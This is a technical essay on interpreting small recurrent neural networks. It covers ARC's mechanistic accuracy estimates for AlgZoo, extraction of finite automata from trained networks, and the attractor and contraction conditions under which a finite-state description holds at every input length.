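ARC wants a "mechanistic estimate" of each network's accuracy, meaning one deduced from the weights instead of from test runs. For a network with ten possible answers, 10% is a crude mechanistic estimate that takes no analysis. The baseline for a good one is sampling with the same amount of computation. AlgZoo's target is accuracy on standard Gaussian sequences, the familiar inputs, so it doesn't cover unfamiliar ones. The forecasts below about unfamiliar inputs follow from the published equations and weights.

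ARC's analysis of the smallest network, with two units and two numbers to read, led to a version with round weights that is always right:

U = (1, −1), W = [−1, 1; 1, −1], V = [1, −1; −1, 1]

(Semicolons separate the rows.) With only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. For the input (3, 1), the first step gives ReLU(3, −3) = (3, 0), and the second gives ReLU(−3 + 1, 3 − 1) = (0, 2). The scores are −2 and 2, so the answer is position two, where the 1 is. For (1, 3), the states are (1, 0) and (2, 0), and the scores are 2 and −2, so the answer is position one. Working through both signs of the first number shows that the scores always equal x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁, where x₀ is the first number and x₁ the second. This region-by-region calculation proves that the network compares every pair of numbers by subtracting them.

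The program doesn't cover what happens when the network runs for extra steps with zero input. If the handcrafted network receives an extra zero after (3, 1), its state moves from (0, 2) to (2, 0) and its answer switches to position one. This is wrong, since 1 is still the second-largest of 3, 1 and 0. Another zero switches the answer back. At zero input the network has a 2-cycle, so its answer depends on whether the number of extra steps is odd or even. The ranges that ARC gives for the trained network's weights imply the same alternation whenever exactly one unit is active after the second number.

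The trained network has 10 parameters. ARC's derivation of its error rate starts from the difference between the two scores, which is a linear function of x₀ and x₁ on each of six wedges of the plane. In four of the wedges, the coefficients guarantee the right answer. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the answer should change. In these two wedges the difference is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, and the two coefficients differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network changes its answer along a slightly tilted line. It answers wrongly in the two slivers between that line and the correct one, which lie on opposite sides of the origin and have a combined angle of about 1/2,048 radian. Gaussian pairs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is 1/2,048 divided by a full turn of 2π, or about 1 in 13,000. The measured rate is very close to this.

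ARC also has a stricter standard, called surprise accounting. It adds up, in bits, how unlikely each fact used in the explanation would have been by chance, plus whatever remains unexplained. ARC counts a network as fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training put into it. Here the signs and sizes of the weights contribute 14 bits, the four easy wedges 4, and the near-equality of the coefficients about 22. The total of about 40 bits is plausibly close to the amount of optimisation from training.

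Analyzing the wedges one by one quickly becomes impractical for larger networks. The next network has four units and 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input, and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries among its weights to avoid checking each region separately, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC believes it more or less understands this network, though it is less sure than with the smaller one. The analysis also led to a handcrafted version with 99.99% accuracy.

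With 16 units and ten numbers, the upper limit is again 2^160 sequences of patterns. The true count is lower, because the first number allows only two patterns, one for each sign, and the first two numbers together allow at most 34. But the count grows exponentially with each further number, so ARC gave up on checking regions. This 432-parameter network is right 95.3% of the time, and ARC doesn't claim to understand it.

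### Multiplying the inputs and shifting them

One exact prediction about unfamiliar inputs needs no understanding of the weights at all. For any positive number c, ReLU(cv) = c ReLU(v). Multiply every input by c. The starting state is zero, so it doesn't change. If the state at some step is c times what it was before, the next state is

ReLU(W c h(t) + U c x(t)) = c ReLU(W h(t) + U x(t))

which is again c times what it was. By induction this holds at every step, so all the scores are multiplied by c and the highest stays the highest. The network's answer can't change. On numbers a thousand times larger than any it met in training, the 432-parameter network is still right 95.3% of the time, and it makes its mistakes on the same sequences (short of numerical overflow). Its confidence does change. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, and larger scores make those probabilities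 more extreme, so wrong answers become more confident.

This holds for every network in the family, trained or not. It need not hold for networks with biases, because b doesn't grow with the inputs. But as the inputs grow, b matters less, and over a fixed number of steps the answer approaches that of the same network without biases, unless two scores tie. A negative c is different because it turns the second-largest number into the second-smallest and also switches different units on.

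The argument also limits the kind of memory such a network can have. If h is a fixed point at zero input, then 2h and 0.1h are fixed points too. Nonzero fixed points therefore come in half-lines, so a network without biases can't hold a value at an isolated attractor like the ±0.96 of the one-unit tanh memory, and its stored quantities are graded. Discrete behaviour is still possible, because a unit may be silent or active and a state may point in one of a few directions, but the network doesn't restore the size of a stored number after a disturbance.

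Adding a constant to every input, like multiplying, keeps the numbers in the same order and so doesn't change the task, but it does make the network less accurate. The sliver of input pairs that the 10-parameter network gets wrong widens with distance from the origin. When 1,000 is added to both inputs, the sliver is about half a unit wide. Two Gaussian numbers typically differ by only about 1.4, so roughly one pair in seven falls in the sliver. With a shift of a million, the network should give the same answer to practically every pair and be right half the time. These figures are calculated from ARC's coefficients rather than measured, but a thousand runs would be enough to check them.

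The program "report the smaller number" describes this network almost perfectly on familiar inputs, but it doesn't show that the network still works when its inputs are multiplied by 1,000 and fails when they are shifted by 1,000. The weights show both. Someone who already suspected the shift could have found the failure with less work by sampling.

### Partial accounts of the 432-parameter network

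Since they couldn't check its regions, ARC's researchers looked for units with recognisable jobs. The two that track the running maximum, numbered 2 and 4, follow these rules after rounding the weights:

n₂(t+1) = ReLU(n₂(t) + n₄(t))

n₄(t+1) = ReLU(x(t) − n₂(t) − n₄(t))

Given 1, 3 and 2, the pair goes through (0, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 0), and its sum is always the largest number so far. A programmer would write this as m = max(m, x). In the dynamical description, every state with n₂ positive and n₄ at zero is a fixed point when the input is zero, so the pair has a line attractor. The two descriptions agree here as long as rounding the weights has little effect. If a weight of 1 were really 0.99, the decay would hardly matter over ten numbers, but after a hundred steps of zero input the pair would have lost 63% of the stored maximum.

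Three more units each subtract, approximately, the latest number from the largest number in a set. For unit 7, the set is every number so far, and units 6 and 1 each leave out one recent number. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC extended this idea into a handcrafted network of 22 units that leaves out each of the ten positions in turn and reaches 99% accuracy. But ARC couldn't match most of the trained units to the handcrafted ones. Most of the remaining 11 have dense connections, and ARC hasn't accounted for the errors in its approximations.

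Even this partial explanation allows a prediction about unfamiliar inputs. All five formulas treat the running maximum as zero until a positive number arrives. This rarely matters in training, because ten Gaussian numbers are all negative in only one sequence in 1,024. But if every input were 5 lower, the five units would retain only the size of the latest number. Whether the network still gets the right answer would depend on the 11 units that ARC hasn't explained.

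Readers of ARC's post took up the challenge in the comments, though their work is informal and unreviewed. One reader modelled units 1, 6, 7 and 8 as a weighted sum of the running maximum and the running second-largest, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the maximum arrived. The fit was good (R² = 0.992, though nearer 0.95 on some subsets), but the reader could only partly explain how the network's weights produce this behaviour.

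Martin Keane went further towards a dynamical account. Keane set all the numbers except the largest two to zero, which raised the accuracy to 100%. These inputs are unfamiliar, since Gaussian sequences practically never contain an exact zero, yet the network is more accurate on them than on familiar ones. The errors must therefore come from interference by the other eight numbers. When those are zero, the hidden state follows a spiral, and the output weights convert its angle into a position. A smaller offset, about a quarter the size, helps to distinguish whether the largest number comes before or after the second largest.

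Keane then noticed that the pattern of active units is fairly stable after a large number arrives. Once the patterns are known, the matrices for the steps after the second of the two numbers can be multiplied into a single matrix, an effective linear operator. There are 90 of these operators, one for each ordered pair of positions, down from 2^160. Each operator's largest eigenvalue lay between 0.76 and 1.05 in absolute value when the largest number came first, and between 1.37 and 2.91 when it came second, so the order of the two numbers changes the dynamics considerably. Disabling almost any unit greatly reduced accuracy, which suggests that no small subset of units is enough to perform the task.

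This shortcut applies to the network only when eight inputs are silenced, and it starts from patterns that Keane observed by running the network. ARC's challenge is to deduce an accuracy figure from the weights when all ten numbers are present.

The challenge still seems to be open. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk from 31 August, Hilton (2026) still describes the models as uninterpreted and says that matching sampling can be surprisingly difficult. ARC has done better with networks that are larger but simpler in other ways. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* studies ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, no recurrence and random weights. The best methods beat sampling over compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation for the same error. Such methods can exploit the known statistics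 of random weights, but would first have to find the structure that training gives to weights. The paper's conclusion names trained networks as the next step.

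## Extracting a finite automaton from a trained network

With 16 hidden units, exact analysis of a network's weights already involves more cases than any computer can check. The size of an automaton depends on the task rather than on the size of the network. A machine that detects three 0s in a row in a string of 0s and 1s needs four states, whether the network that learned the task has two hidden units or five hundred. Extraction may therefore find a small automaton even in a network whose weights nobody can analyse.

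An engineer with a faithful automaton for a network could compare it with the automaton for the intended task and compute an input on which the network fails, instead of waiting for random tests to find one. Standard algorithms can decide whether two automata agree on every string, of any length, and if they don't, find the shortest string on which they differ.

A regular language is a set of strings that some finite automaton recognises. If a network classifies every string correctly for such a language, merging the equivalent states among those it can reach gives the smallest automaton for the language. The automaton is therefore a property of the network, rather than a convenient description that depends on how the researcher looks at it.

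Nobody can test a network on every string, so in practice extraction is approximate. *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, a review of the field, describes the aim as a model that mimics the network "to a satisfactory degree" while being more transparent. The standard for a satisfactory match depends on whether the extracted model is meant to do the task or predict the network. These goals can differ greatly on unfamiliar strings, where the network may make errors that a model predicting it would have to reproduce.

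### Dividing the state space into cells

The methods of the 1990s rely on the tendency of hidden states to cluster after training on a regular language. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, treat these clusters as the states of an automaton and locate them with a grid. Their method requires the trained network, its starting state and the training strings.

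1. Divide the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals. With N units this gives q^N cells.
2. Make the cell that contains the starting state the first state of the automaton.
3. Apply each input symbol and note which cell the network moves to. A new cell becomes a new state, and a cell already on the list only adds a transition.
4. Continue from each new cell, letting the hidden state that first reached it stand for the whole cell, until every transition is filled in.
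5. Mark the states where the network's output is above 0.5 as accepting, and merge equivalent states with a standard algorithm.

In their worked example, a network with two hidden units has learned to reject strings with three 0s in a row. With q = 3, there are nine cells. The search visits six of them, and merging reduces the six resulting states to the four that the task requires.

Step 4 is the weak point, because other hidden states in the same cell may behave differently. The extracted automaton can therefore depend on q. Omlin and Giles extracted different automata from a single network by setting q to 3, 6 and 8. All three classified the 1,000 training strings correctly, but only the one from q = 3 was right for the task in general. They recommend the smallest q whose automaton agrees with the training strings.

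To test this rule, they trained 25 networks with eight hidden units on 1,000 strings labelled by a random ten-state automaton. The table gives the average error rates of the networks and the extracted automata on other strings.

| Test strings | Networks | Automata with the smallest q | Other automata that fit the training strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings up to length 15 | 0.84% | 0.01% | 0.18% |
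| 1,000 random strings of length 100 | 4.61% | 0.02% | 2.00% |
| 1,000 random strings of length 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |

The recommended automata do the task far better than the networks they came from, which is excellent if you want an automaton to use in place of the network, but they are poor predictors of the networks' behavior. A network that is wrong on 4.59% of long strings and an automaton that is wrong on 0.02% must disagree on about 4.6%, so the automaton predicts almost none of the network's errors. Assuming that the network is always right would work about as well. The finer automata err about as often as the networks at length 1,000, and may reproduce some of the networks' errors. But Omlin and Giles compared both the networks and the automata only with the correct answers, so their figures don't show whether the two err on the same strings.

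### Learning the automaton from queries

When the grid is chosen in advance, there is no way to detect during extraction that it is too coarse, and a fine grid soon has too many cells to explore. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) split each hidden unit's range in two (q = 2) on networks with 50 or more hidden units. After 1,000 seconds the extraction was still incomplete, and the partial automaton often had more than 60,000 states but covered almost no strings of length 1,000.

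Weiss and colleagues' own method uses L\*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns an automaton from a teacher that can answer two kinds of query: whether a given string belongs to the language, and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher must supply a counterexample. They use the trained network as the teacher.

Suppose that the network accepts exactly the strings without three 0s in a row. It accepts the empty string, 0 and 1, so L\* proposes a one-state automaton that accepts everything. The counterexample 000 leads it to try strings with the endings 0 and 00 added, and to record whether the network accepts the result:

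| String | No ending | Ending 0 | Ending 00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | yes | yes |
| 0 | yes | yes | no |
| 00 | yes | no | no |
| 000 | no | no | no |

Strings with identical rows count as the same state, so the four different rows give the four states. L\* does not use the network's hidden states.

The other kind of query is harder to answer because nobody can compare an automaton with a network on every string. Weiss and colleagues instead compare the automaton with a second, rough model of the network, which divides its state space into regions and starts with only one. They follow both models through the same strings, shortest first. If two strings lead to the same region but to different automaton states, there is an ending that the automaton accepts from one state and rejects from the other. They add that ending to both strings and run them through the network. If the network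 classifies either string differently from the automaton, they have a counterexample. Otherwise the region was too coarse, and they split it. The process ends when the two models agree or time runs out.

Every counterexample is a real string on which the network and the proposed automaton differ. Agreement between the two models of the network is weaker evidence, because both can be wrong about it. In one of 54 trials on random regular languages, the method accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly, though the target had five states.

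The networks were GRUs and LSTMs, two designs that use gates to control what the hidden state retains. Extraction succeeded in most trials, recovering the exact target language in 36. For the nine GRU networks trained on ten-state languages, the automata agreed with the networks on about 99.9% of random strings of length 1,000, although no training string was longer than 26. The figure was about 93% for the three largest LSTM networks, whose extraction ran out of time. The automata thus predicted the networks' behavior well at unfamiliar lengths. But where the automaton is identical to the target, it predicts that the network will keep doing its task correctly, which is also the simplest baseline.

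One of the networks that had learned something else was an LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses. It made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign, while random sampling found no such error in 400 seconds. Trying to extract an automaton was therefore a better way to find errors than sampling, even though it never produced a good automaton. After about three minutes, L\* produced one with 134 states, but it did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton describes this network.

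In another case the method did extract an automaton that reproduced the network's mistakes. The task was to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 all appear in order, with letters scattered among them. L\* proposed the correct automaton after 9.5 seconds. After another 85 seconds it found that the network, which was also perfect on its training and test sets, accepted "aca11". The final automaton had 118 states and agreed with the network on every training string and on more than 99.9% of random ones. The agreement on random strings is weak evidence that the two match, because almost none of those strings have the digits in order and a machine that rejected everything would score about as well. A better test would use long strings that nearly satisfy the rule.

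No finite automaton can recognize properly nested brackets at every depth, so the extraction produced a series of automata. Each counterexample added one level of nesting, until the method found an unbalanced string that the GRU network accepted.

### From hidden states to code

A finite automaton is a clumsy description of a network that adds numbers, because it needs a separate state for every possible total. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) therefore extract Python code with variables. Their system, MIPS, starts from examples of a task, each of which pairs one or two input lists of 10 or 20 numbers with an output list.

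1. Train networks of different sizes and keep the smallest that reaches 100% accuracy on test examples.
2. Change the coordinates of the hidden state so that the weights become simpler but the network's behaviour stays the same. Round any weight within 0.01 of an integer.
3. Record the hidden states and look for clusters that form a regular grid, which would represent integers, or whose number is a power of two, which would represent bits.
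4. Relabel each hidden state with its integers or bits, tabulate the update map, and search for the shortest formula that fits the table.

The third step is simplest with one hidden unit. If its values are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, the gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5. The values are therefore 0.2 plus 1.5 times the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5.

For binary addition, the hidden states formed four clusters, which encode two bits. MIPS found that one bit is the current digit of the sum and the other is the carry, as in ordinary column addition, but in base two. Each step adds three bits, the two inputs and the old carry. The digit is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two are.

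MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, producing code that did each with 100% accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest language model, got three attempts per task and solved 30, but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. Michaud and colleagues had removed tasks that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so MIPS's 30 failures came from extraction. In some cases, noise or nonlinearity distorted the grid enough to put a few wrong entries in the table. In others, such as finding the most frequent number in a list, the network used continuous variables, so there was no grid to find.

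Michaud and colleagues also used Dafny, a program-verification tool, to prove that the addition code works for all binary numbers, which testing alone could not establish. The proof covers only the code, so the network may still fail on numbers longer than those it was tested on. As with ARC's running maximum, rounding a weight to 1 can hide a slow drift. If the true weight in a running total is 1.0005, the first number's contribution grows by 1% over 20 steps and by 65% over 1,000, while the extracted code still adds correctly.

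### Networks that merge states

Even when an automaton gives the right answers, the network may organise its hidden states differently. In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied this by starting from the correct automaton. They generated about 500 regular languages, whose smallest automata had up to 14 states, trained a network on each, and then trained a linear classifier to read the automaton's current state from the network's hidden state.

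The classifier's accuracy was generally not very high and fell as the automata got larger. Nonlinear classifiers did no better. But when the researchers merged pairs of automaton states, each time choosing the pair whose merger most improved accuracy, a few mergers were usually enough to reach 90%. Any merger makes classification easier by leaving fewer states to distinguish, so they also tried random mergers, which helped less. Many of the chosen mergers made sense. For simple email addresses, the first states to merge included two that each read a run of letters, at different places in the address. For dates, states corresponding to the same position in the string tended to merge.

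This is hard to reconcile with perfect performance. Any two states of a smallest automaton require different answers for some ending, or they would be one state. A network that merged them would give the same answer for both on that ending and get one wrong. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved the general result that a network performing a finite-state computation must organise its state space to mimic the smallest automaton. So either the networks keep the distinction in a form that the classifiers did not detect, or they make mistakes on some strings. Mistakes are quite possible, since the networks only had to pass an accuracy threshold.

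If they do make mistakes, the merged automaton is more useful for prediction. It accepts everything the original accepts plus some malformed strings, which one can then run through the network. For example, a network that confuses two parts of an email address might accept an address with a part missing. A different network, trained on a different alphabet, made this kind of error when it accepted "25.net".

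### Kolen's objection

Kolen argued against extraction in 1993, before most of these results, partly because networks can be sensitive to initial conditions. His example is a network with three hidden units and no input, which outputs A when the first unit is negative and B otherwise. He started it from 1,000 hidden states inside a ball of radius 0.01. All of them give A, and one step later all give B. By the seventh step the points lie on both sides of the output boundary, and by the fiftieth they have spread over the whole region that the network visits. If an extraction method puts the 1,000 starting states in one cell, that cell will lead sometimes to A and sometimes to B, which makes the deterministic network look random.

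A finer grid only delays the problem. One example, which Kolen also uses, is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part. The output is A if the number is below one half and B if it is above. Two numbers that start 0.001 apart are about 0.5 apart after nine steps. A table with 1,000 cells can therefore predict about ten outputs, and a table with a million cells about twenty. Each further output requires doubling the number of cells.

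Kolen's other argument is that the choice of regions can determine what kind of machine the researcher finds. The example is a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. At regular intervals, an observer writes r if the dot is on the right and l if it is on the left. The record consists of runs of r followed by runs of l, whose lengths differ by at most one. No finite automaton can recognise the collection of possible patterns from many wheels turning at different speeds, because it would have to remember the length of a run of r, however long, to check the run of l. The collection needs a context-free grammar, the next level up in the standard hierarchy of formal languages. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the same wheels produce a collection that needs a context-sensitive grammar, which is higher still. Kolen concludes that the researcher's bias makes a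 dynamical system equivalent to a finite automaton.

Omlin and Giles got three automata from one network by changing q, so this does happen in practice. But in a classification task the researcher doesn't choose what to observe, because the trained output function determines which hidden states mean "accept" and therefore which are equivalent. A grid is only a guess about that equivalence, and Weiss and colleagues correct such guesses by running the network. The wheels are also a special case, because a single wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three patterns. The unlimited collection comes from pooling many wheels.

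The argument from sensitivity is correct where small differences between hidden states grow, but not where nearby states converge. There, the error from using one hidden state to represent its whole cell shrinks at every step. This is why the two-state table for the one-unit memory makes no errors on pulses of +3 and −3.

Kolen's three-unit network shows that such networks exist, but its weights are fixed whole numbers and he describes no training, so it doesn't show that training produces them. For regular languages, the evidence suggests that training often does produce convergence. Fanelli and Manolios (1994), in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, trained networks on short strings and found that they often classified every test string correctly, up to length 1,000. They report that with enough training a network can become a true finite automaton,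 because of the attractors it forms. The results of Weiss and colleagues at length 1,000 also suggest convergence, since a ten-state table could hardly predict the answer after 1,000 symbols if small differences kept growing.

Running a particular network on the same string from two slightly different hidden states, and measuring the gap between the resulting states, shows whether they converge. This check has to use the unfamiliar inputs, because states that converge on familiar inputs may not converge on unfamiliar ones. In the one-unit memory, a weak pulse can leave the state near zero, where differences double at each step. A grid with q = 3 puts the states 0.01 and −0.01 in the same cell, but they end up in opposite memories. Kolen's objection therefore applies near the boundary between two basins, even in a network without chaos.

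### An automaton on a limit cycle

A network can also implement an automaton without converging to separate attractors. In *Recurrent networks recognize patterns with low-dimensional oscillations*, Murray (2023) trained a 100-unit network on a task based on the card game SET. The network received three colours in turn, each green, purple or red, and had to output +1 if they were all the same or all different, and −1 otherwise. Without noise, it classified all 27 possible sequences correctly.

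The hidden state went round a limit cycle, rather than moving between attracting fixed points with each colour as Murray had expected. It completed two turns in a trial without colours. Purple moved it about 120° forward along the cycle, red moved it about 120° back, and green had little effect. If these shifts add up to a multiple of 360°, as they do for three purples, three reds or one of each colour, the state returns to the phase it would have had without any colours, where the output is +1. Any other combination leaves it 120° ahead or behind, where the output is −1.

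This is an automaton with three states, but each state is a phase relative to an undisturbed cycle and has no fixed location in the state space. Extracting it by clustering would be difficult, because the hidden state keeps moving while the automaton's state stays the same. Murray used the three-state description to predict the final phase for sequences such as purple, green, purple, and the trained network reached the predicted phase. A hand-built oscillator with the same phase shifts also reproduced the main features of the network's activity.

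Murray's training and test trials all had three colours and lasted 500 milliseconds, so both descriptions make untested predictions about longer trials. The automaton predicts that the output for a longer sequence should be +1 whenever the number of purples minus the number of reds is a multiple of three. Only the limit cycle predicts that waiting should change the output. The hand-built oscillator has a period of 290 milliseconds, so reading the output half a cycle late, at about 145 milliseconds, should make valid sets come out as invalid.

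The cycle also gives a reason to doubt that the automaton's rule holds for long sequences. A limit cycle pulls the state back if something pushes it off the loop, but it doesn't correct a shift along the loop. Unless the colours correct the phase, small phase errors will add up. Murray kept the automaton simple by treating green as having no effect, although it did disturb the network slightly. If each green shifted the phase by 10°, three greens would make little difference to the answer, but twelve would move the network into the next state.

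## When a finite-state description holds at every length

Murray's three-state automaton is right for three colours, but small phase errors could make it wrong for thirty. The two-state table for the one-unit memory, by contrast, is right for any number of pulses of +3 and −3. The two cases differ in a property of the update map that one can check a single step at a time.

### The region condition

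Suppose each state q of the automaton has a region R(q) of hidden states, and no two regions overlap. Suppose also that three conditions hold.

1. The network's starting hidden state lies in the region of the automaton's starting state.
2. For every state q and every input symbol, the update map carries all of R(q) into the region of the state that the automaton's table gives next.
3. The output function gives the right output everywhere in R(q), for every q.

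Then the network is correct on every string of these symbols, however long. The proof is by induction. The hidden state starts in the right region, by condition 1. If it is in the right region after t symbols, then by condition 2 it is in the right region after t + 1 symbols, whatever the next symbol is. So the hidden state is always in the right region, and by condition 3 the output is always correct.

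*DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a chapter on discrete-time recurrent networks, uses essentially these conditions to define when a network behaves as a finite-state machine. The regions needn't fill the state space. The conditions don't restrict what the network does outside them, because the listed symbols never take it there.

Condition 2 requires one check for each combination of state and symbol, so the number of checks doesn't grow with the length of the strings. For the one-unit memory, h(t+1) = tanh(2 h(t) + x(t)), let HIGH be the interval from 0.7 to 1 and LOW the interval from −1 to −0.7. The update map increases with h, so we only need to compute where it sends the two ends of each interval.

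| Input | HIGH goes to | LOW goes to |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | above 0.999 | 0.76 to 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.89 to 0.96 | −0.96 to −0.89 |
| −3 | −0.92 to −0.76 | below −0.999 |
| −0.5 | 0.72 to 0.91 | −0.99 to −0.96 |

Every entry lies inside HIGH or LOW, as the automaton requires. The top three rows prove that the two-state table is correct at every length, provided the network starts in one of the two regions. The last row extends the two-state table to an input that never occurred in training. Because the map increases with x, any input between −0.5 and +0.5 maps each region into itself, so the memory survives any sequence of such inputs, however long. An input of −0.6 fails the check because it sends 0.7 to 0.66, which is outside HIGH. Choosing different regions wouldn't help, since 12 steps at −0.6 flip the memory.

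So a fact about the continuous dynamics justifies the program description. Once someone has established the inclusions, they can use the table instead of the weights, but only for inputs made up of the symbols they checked.

### Why contraction protects the regions

In a network with a hundred units, we can't read the regions off a graph, but we can build them when the update map brings nearby states together. We can choose one hidden state to stand for each state of the automaton. Starting from a chosen point, the network won't land exactly on the next one when it reads a symbol, but suppose it always lands within 0.1 of it. Suppose also that the map halves the distance between any two hidden states within 0.2 of the same chosen point.

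Let e be the distance between the actual hidden state and the chosen point. One step halves e and adds at most 0.1:

e(t+1) ≤ 0.5 e(t) + 0.1

Starting from zero, the bound goes 0.1, 0.15, 0.175, 0.1875, and it never passes 0.2, because halving 0.2 and adding 0.1 gives 0.2 again. The balls of radius 0.2 around the chosen points therefore satisfy condition 2. If the balls don't overlap and the output is correct everywhere in each ball, the network is correct at every length.

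If each step multiplies distances by c < 1 and adds an error of at most ε, the total error stays within ε/(1 − c). With ε = 0.1 and c = 0.99, this limit is 10, which is probably too large to be useful. With c = 1 there is no limit, and the same ε could lead to an error of 100 after 1,000 steps.

If the map shrank distances everywhere, the network would lose its memory of earlier inputs. In the one-unit memory, the three trained symbols shrink the distance between any two states within HIGH, or within LOW, to at most 84% of its size. Distances grow only around zero, outside both regions, so Kolen's objection to extraction doesn't apply to a network whose state stays inside them.

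A finite-state description can hold at every length without contraction. For example, a network can have a single number as its hidden state, which starts at 1, changes sign when the network reads the symbol 1, and stays the same when it reads 0. The two regions are the positive and negative numbers, and the sign shows whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. In exact arithmetic this description is correct for every string, although the map never brings two states closer together. But it is only guaranteed to hold at every length if nothing disturbs the network. If each step adds an error of up to 0.001, then in the worst case the state reaches zero after 1,000 steps, and its sign no longer gives the parity.

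### Loops need attractors

Casey proved a converse for networks that have to tolerate disturbance. If a network performs a finite-state computation robustly, its state space must contain disjoint closed regions for the automaton's states, each with some interior, so that a small disturbance doesn't push the network out of the region. Tino and colleagues summarise a further part of the result, that if the smallest automaton has a loop under some symbol, the map for that symbol must have an attractor in the network's state space. The sign-reversing network has no attractors, and it isn't robust.

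How much noise a network can tolerate depends on the kind of noise. Casey's setting allows an error of limited size at each step, which is a fair model of rounding in a computer. Casey argued that networks robust to such errors can perform only finite-state computations. The original proof had a technical mistake, which Casey repaired in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (1998). Maass and Orponen, in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, likewise prove that arbitrarily small amounts of analog noise reduce such systems to the power of finite automata. Under these assumptions, the only program description that can hold robustly at every input length is a finite table.

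Gaussian noise is worse, because it has no maximum size. Maass and Sontag show in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions* that networks under such noise can't recognise many regular languages. In the one-unit memory, for example, a single input below −1.92 is enough to flip the state from its resting value of 0.958. If the input between pulses is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, about one draw in 16,000 is that low, so the memory will almost certainly fail eventually, whatever regions we choose.

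Tino and colleagues tracked the attractors of each symbol's update map as they trained their networks. In a network that mimics an automaton exactly, a loop, where a symbol leaves the automaton in the same state, means only that the symbol's map carries that state's region into itself. In their experiments, however, the stable loops were always attracting fixed points. Cycles in the automaton became attracting cycles of the same length, including one of five steps.

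In their most useful experiment, some of the attractors were missing. The automaton had four states, A to D. The symbol b moved it to the next state, until it reached D and stayed there. The symbol a left the state unchanged and produced an output from 1 to 4, depending on the state. Training strings contained at most five a's in a row. A network with two recurrent units learned these strings perfectly. But its map under a had only two attracting fixed points, one for A and one for D. A third had appeared during training, but a bifurcation in epoch 322 destroyed it.

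The network placed B and C close to the boundary between the two basins. States there approach a saddle, slow down, and then leave towards one attractor or the other. The output is correct while they are near the saddle. The network was still correct for b followed by eight a's, and for two b's followed by ten a's. With more a's, B turned into D and C turned into A.

We can check this account with the weights Tino and colleagues print for epoch 1,000. The saddle lies at about (0.41, 0.98), and its unstable eigenvalue is about 2.1, so each further *a* roughly doubles the distance from the boundary. Lasting eight to ten steps requires a starting distance of about a thousandth or less. Lasting thirty would require less than a billionth, and training on five *a*'s does not require such precision.

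With three recurrent units, the network developed four attracting fixed points during training, one for each loop, and generalised correctly. Both networks had learned the training strings, and either could have yielded the right automaton. Counting each network's attractors under a single repeated symbol distinguishes the two without a test on long strings.

A harder automaton with seven states gave a mixed result. The network had six recurrent units and trained on 3,500 strings of 3 to 35 symbols. Three of the seven loops under a had their own attracting fixed points. The other four states failed once the number of a's exceeded 5, 8, 27 and 40 respectively. Two of them first turned into other states of the automaton, and all four eventually led to a fixed point that matched no state. The failure of these four states could be predicted from their missing attractors, but Tino and colleagues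 had to run the network to find out when each would fail.

### Training with noise

If robustness to noise requires attracting regions, then adding noise during training should encourage a network to form them. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) tested this on nine simple languages and on addition in bases 2 and 4. They trained networks of 20 tanh units, adding noise to each unit's total input in proportion to the unit's previous activity and penalising large weights.

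The noise pushes the active units towards −1 or +1, where the tanh curve is nearly flat. A disturbance of 0.1 changes the output by about 0.1 when the total input is 0, but by only about 0.007 when the total input is 2. The flatness also makes the entries in the Jacobian small, so the same change that reduces the effect of noise makes the update map contract.

In the network they describe for one of the languages, four units were active and the other 16 stayed near zero. The hidden states formed eight compact, separate clusters, so nobody had to choose a grid to divide them. From any cluster, each symbol led to a single other cluster. Merging equivalent clusters gave the smallest automaton for the task, which has five states.

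Oliva and Lago-Fernández then started the network from states displaced at random from the clusters, sometimes so far that individual units were outside the range from −1 to 1. Within a few steps the states returned to the centres of the correct clusters. They repeated the test from all clusters with all strings of five symbols. This amounts to testing the region condition, which is the property that matters for long strings, by sampling displaced states instead of running long strings. It doesn't prove the inclusions, since a rare displacement might still escape.

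For each task, 20 networks were trained on strings of at most 100 symbols and tested on 100 strings of a million symbols. On the two languages for which results are plotted, the noise-trained networks stayed at 100% accuracy throughout. An LSTM began to fail after about 300,000 symbols on one language and much earlier on the other. The LSTM differs from the noise-trained networks in design as well as in training noise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise. The displacement tests are better evidence that contraction was responsible for the accuracy on long strings.

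### How states merge during training

Ordinary training doesn't add noise and rewards a network only for being right on the training strings, so it is surprising that some networks are also right on strings a thousand times longer. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) studies how this happens on the parity task, where the network must output 1 if it has read an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. The smallest automaton that computes parity has two states.

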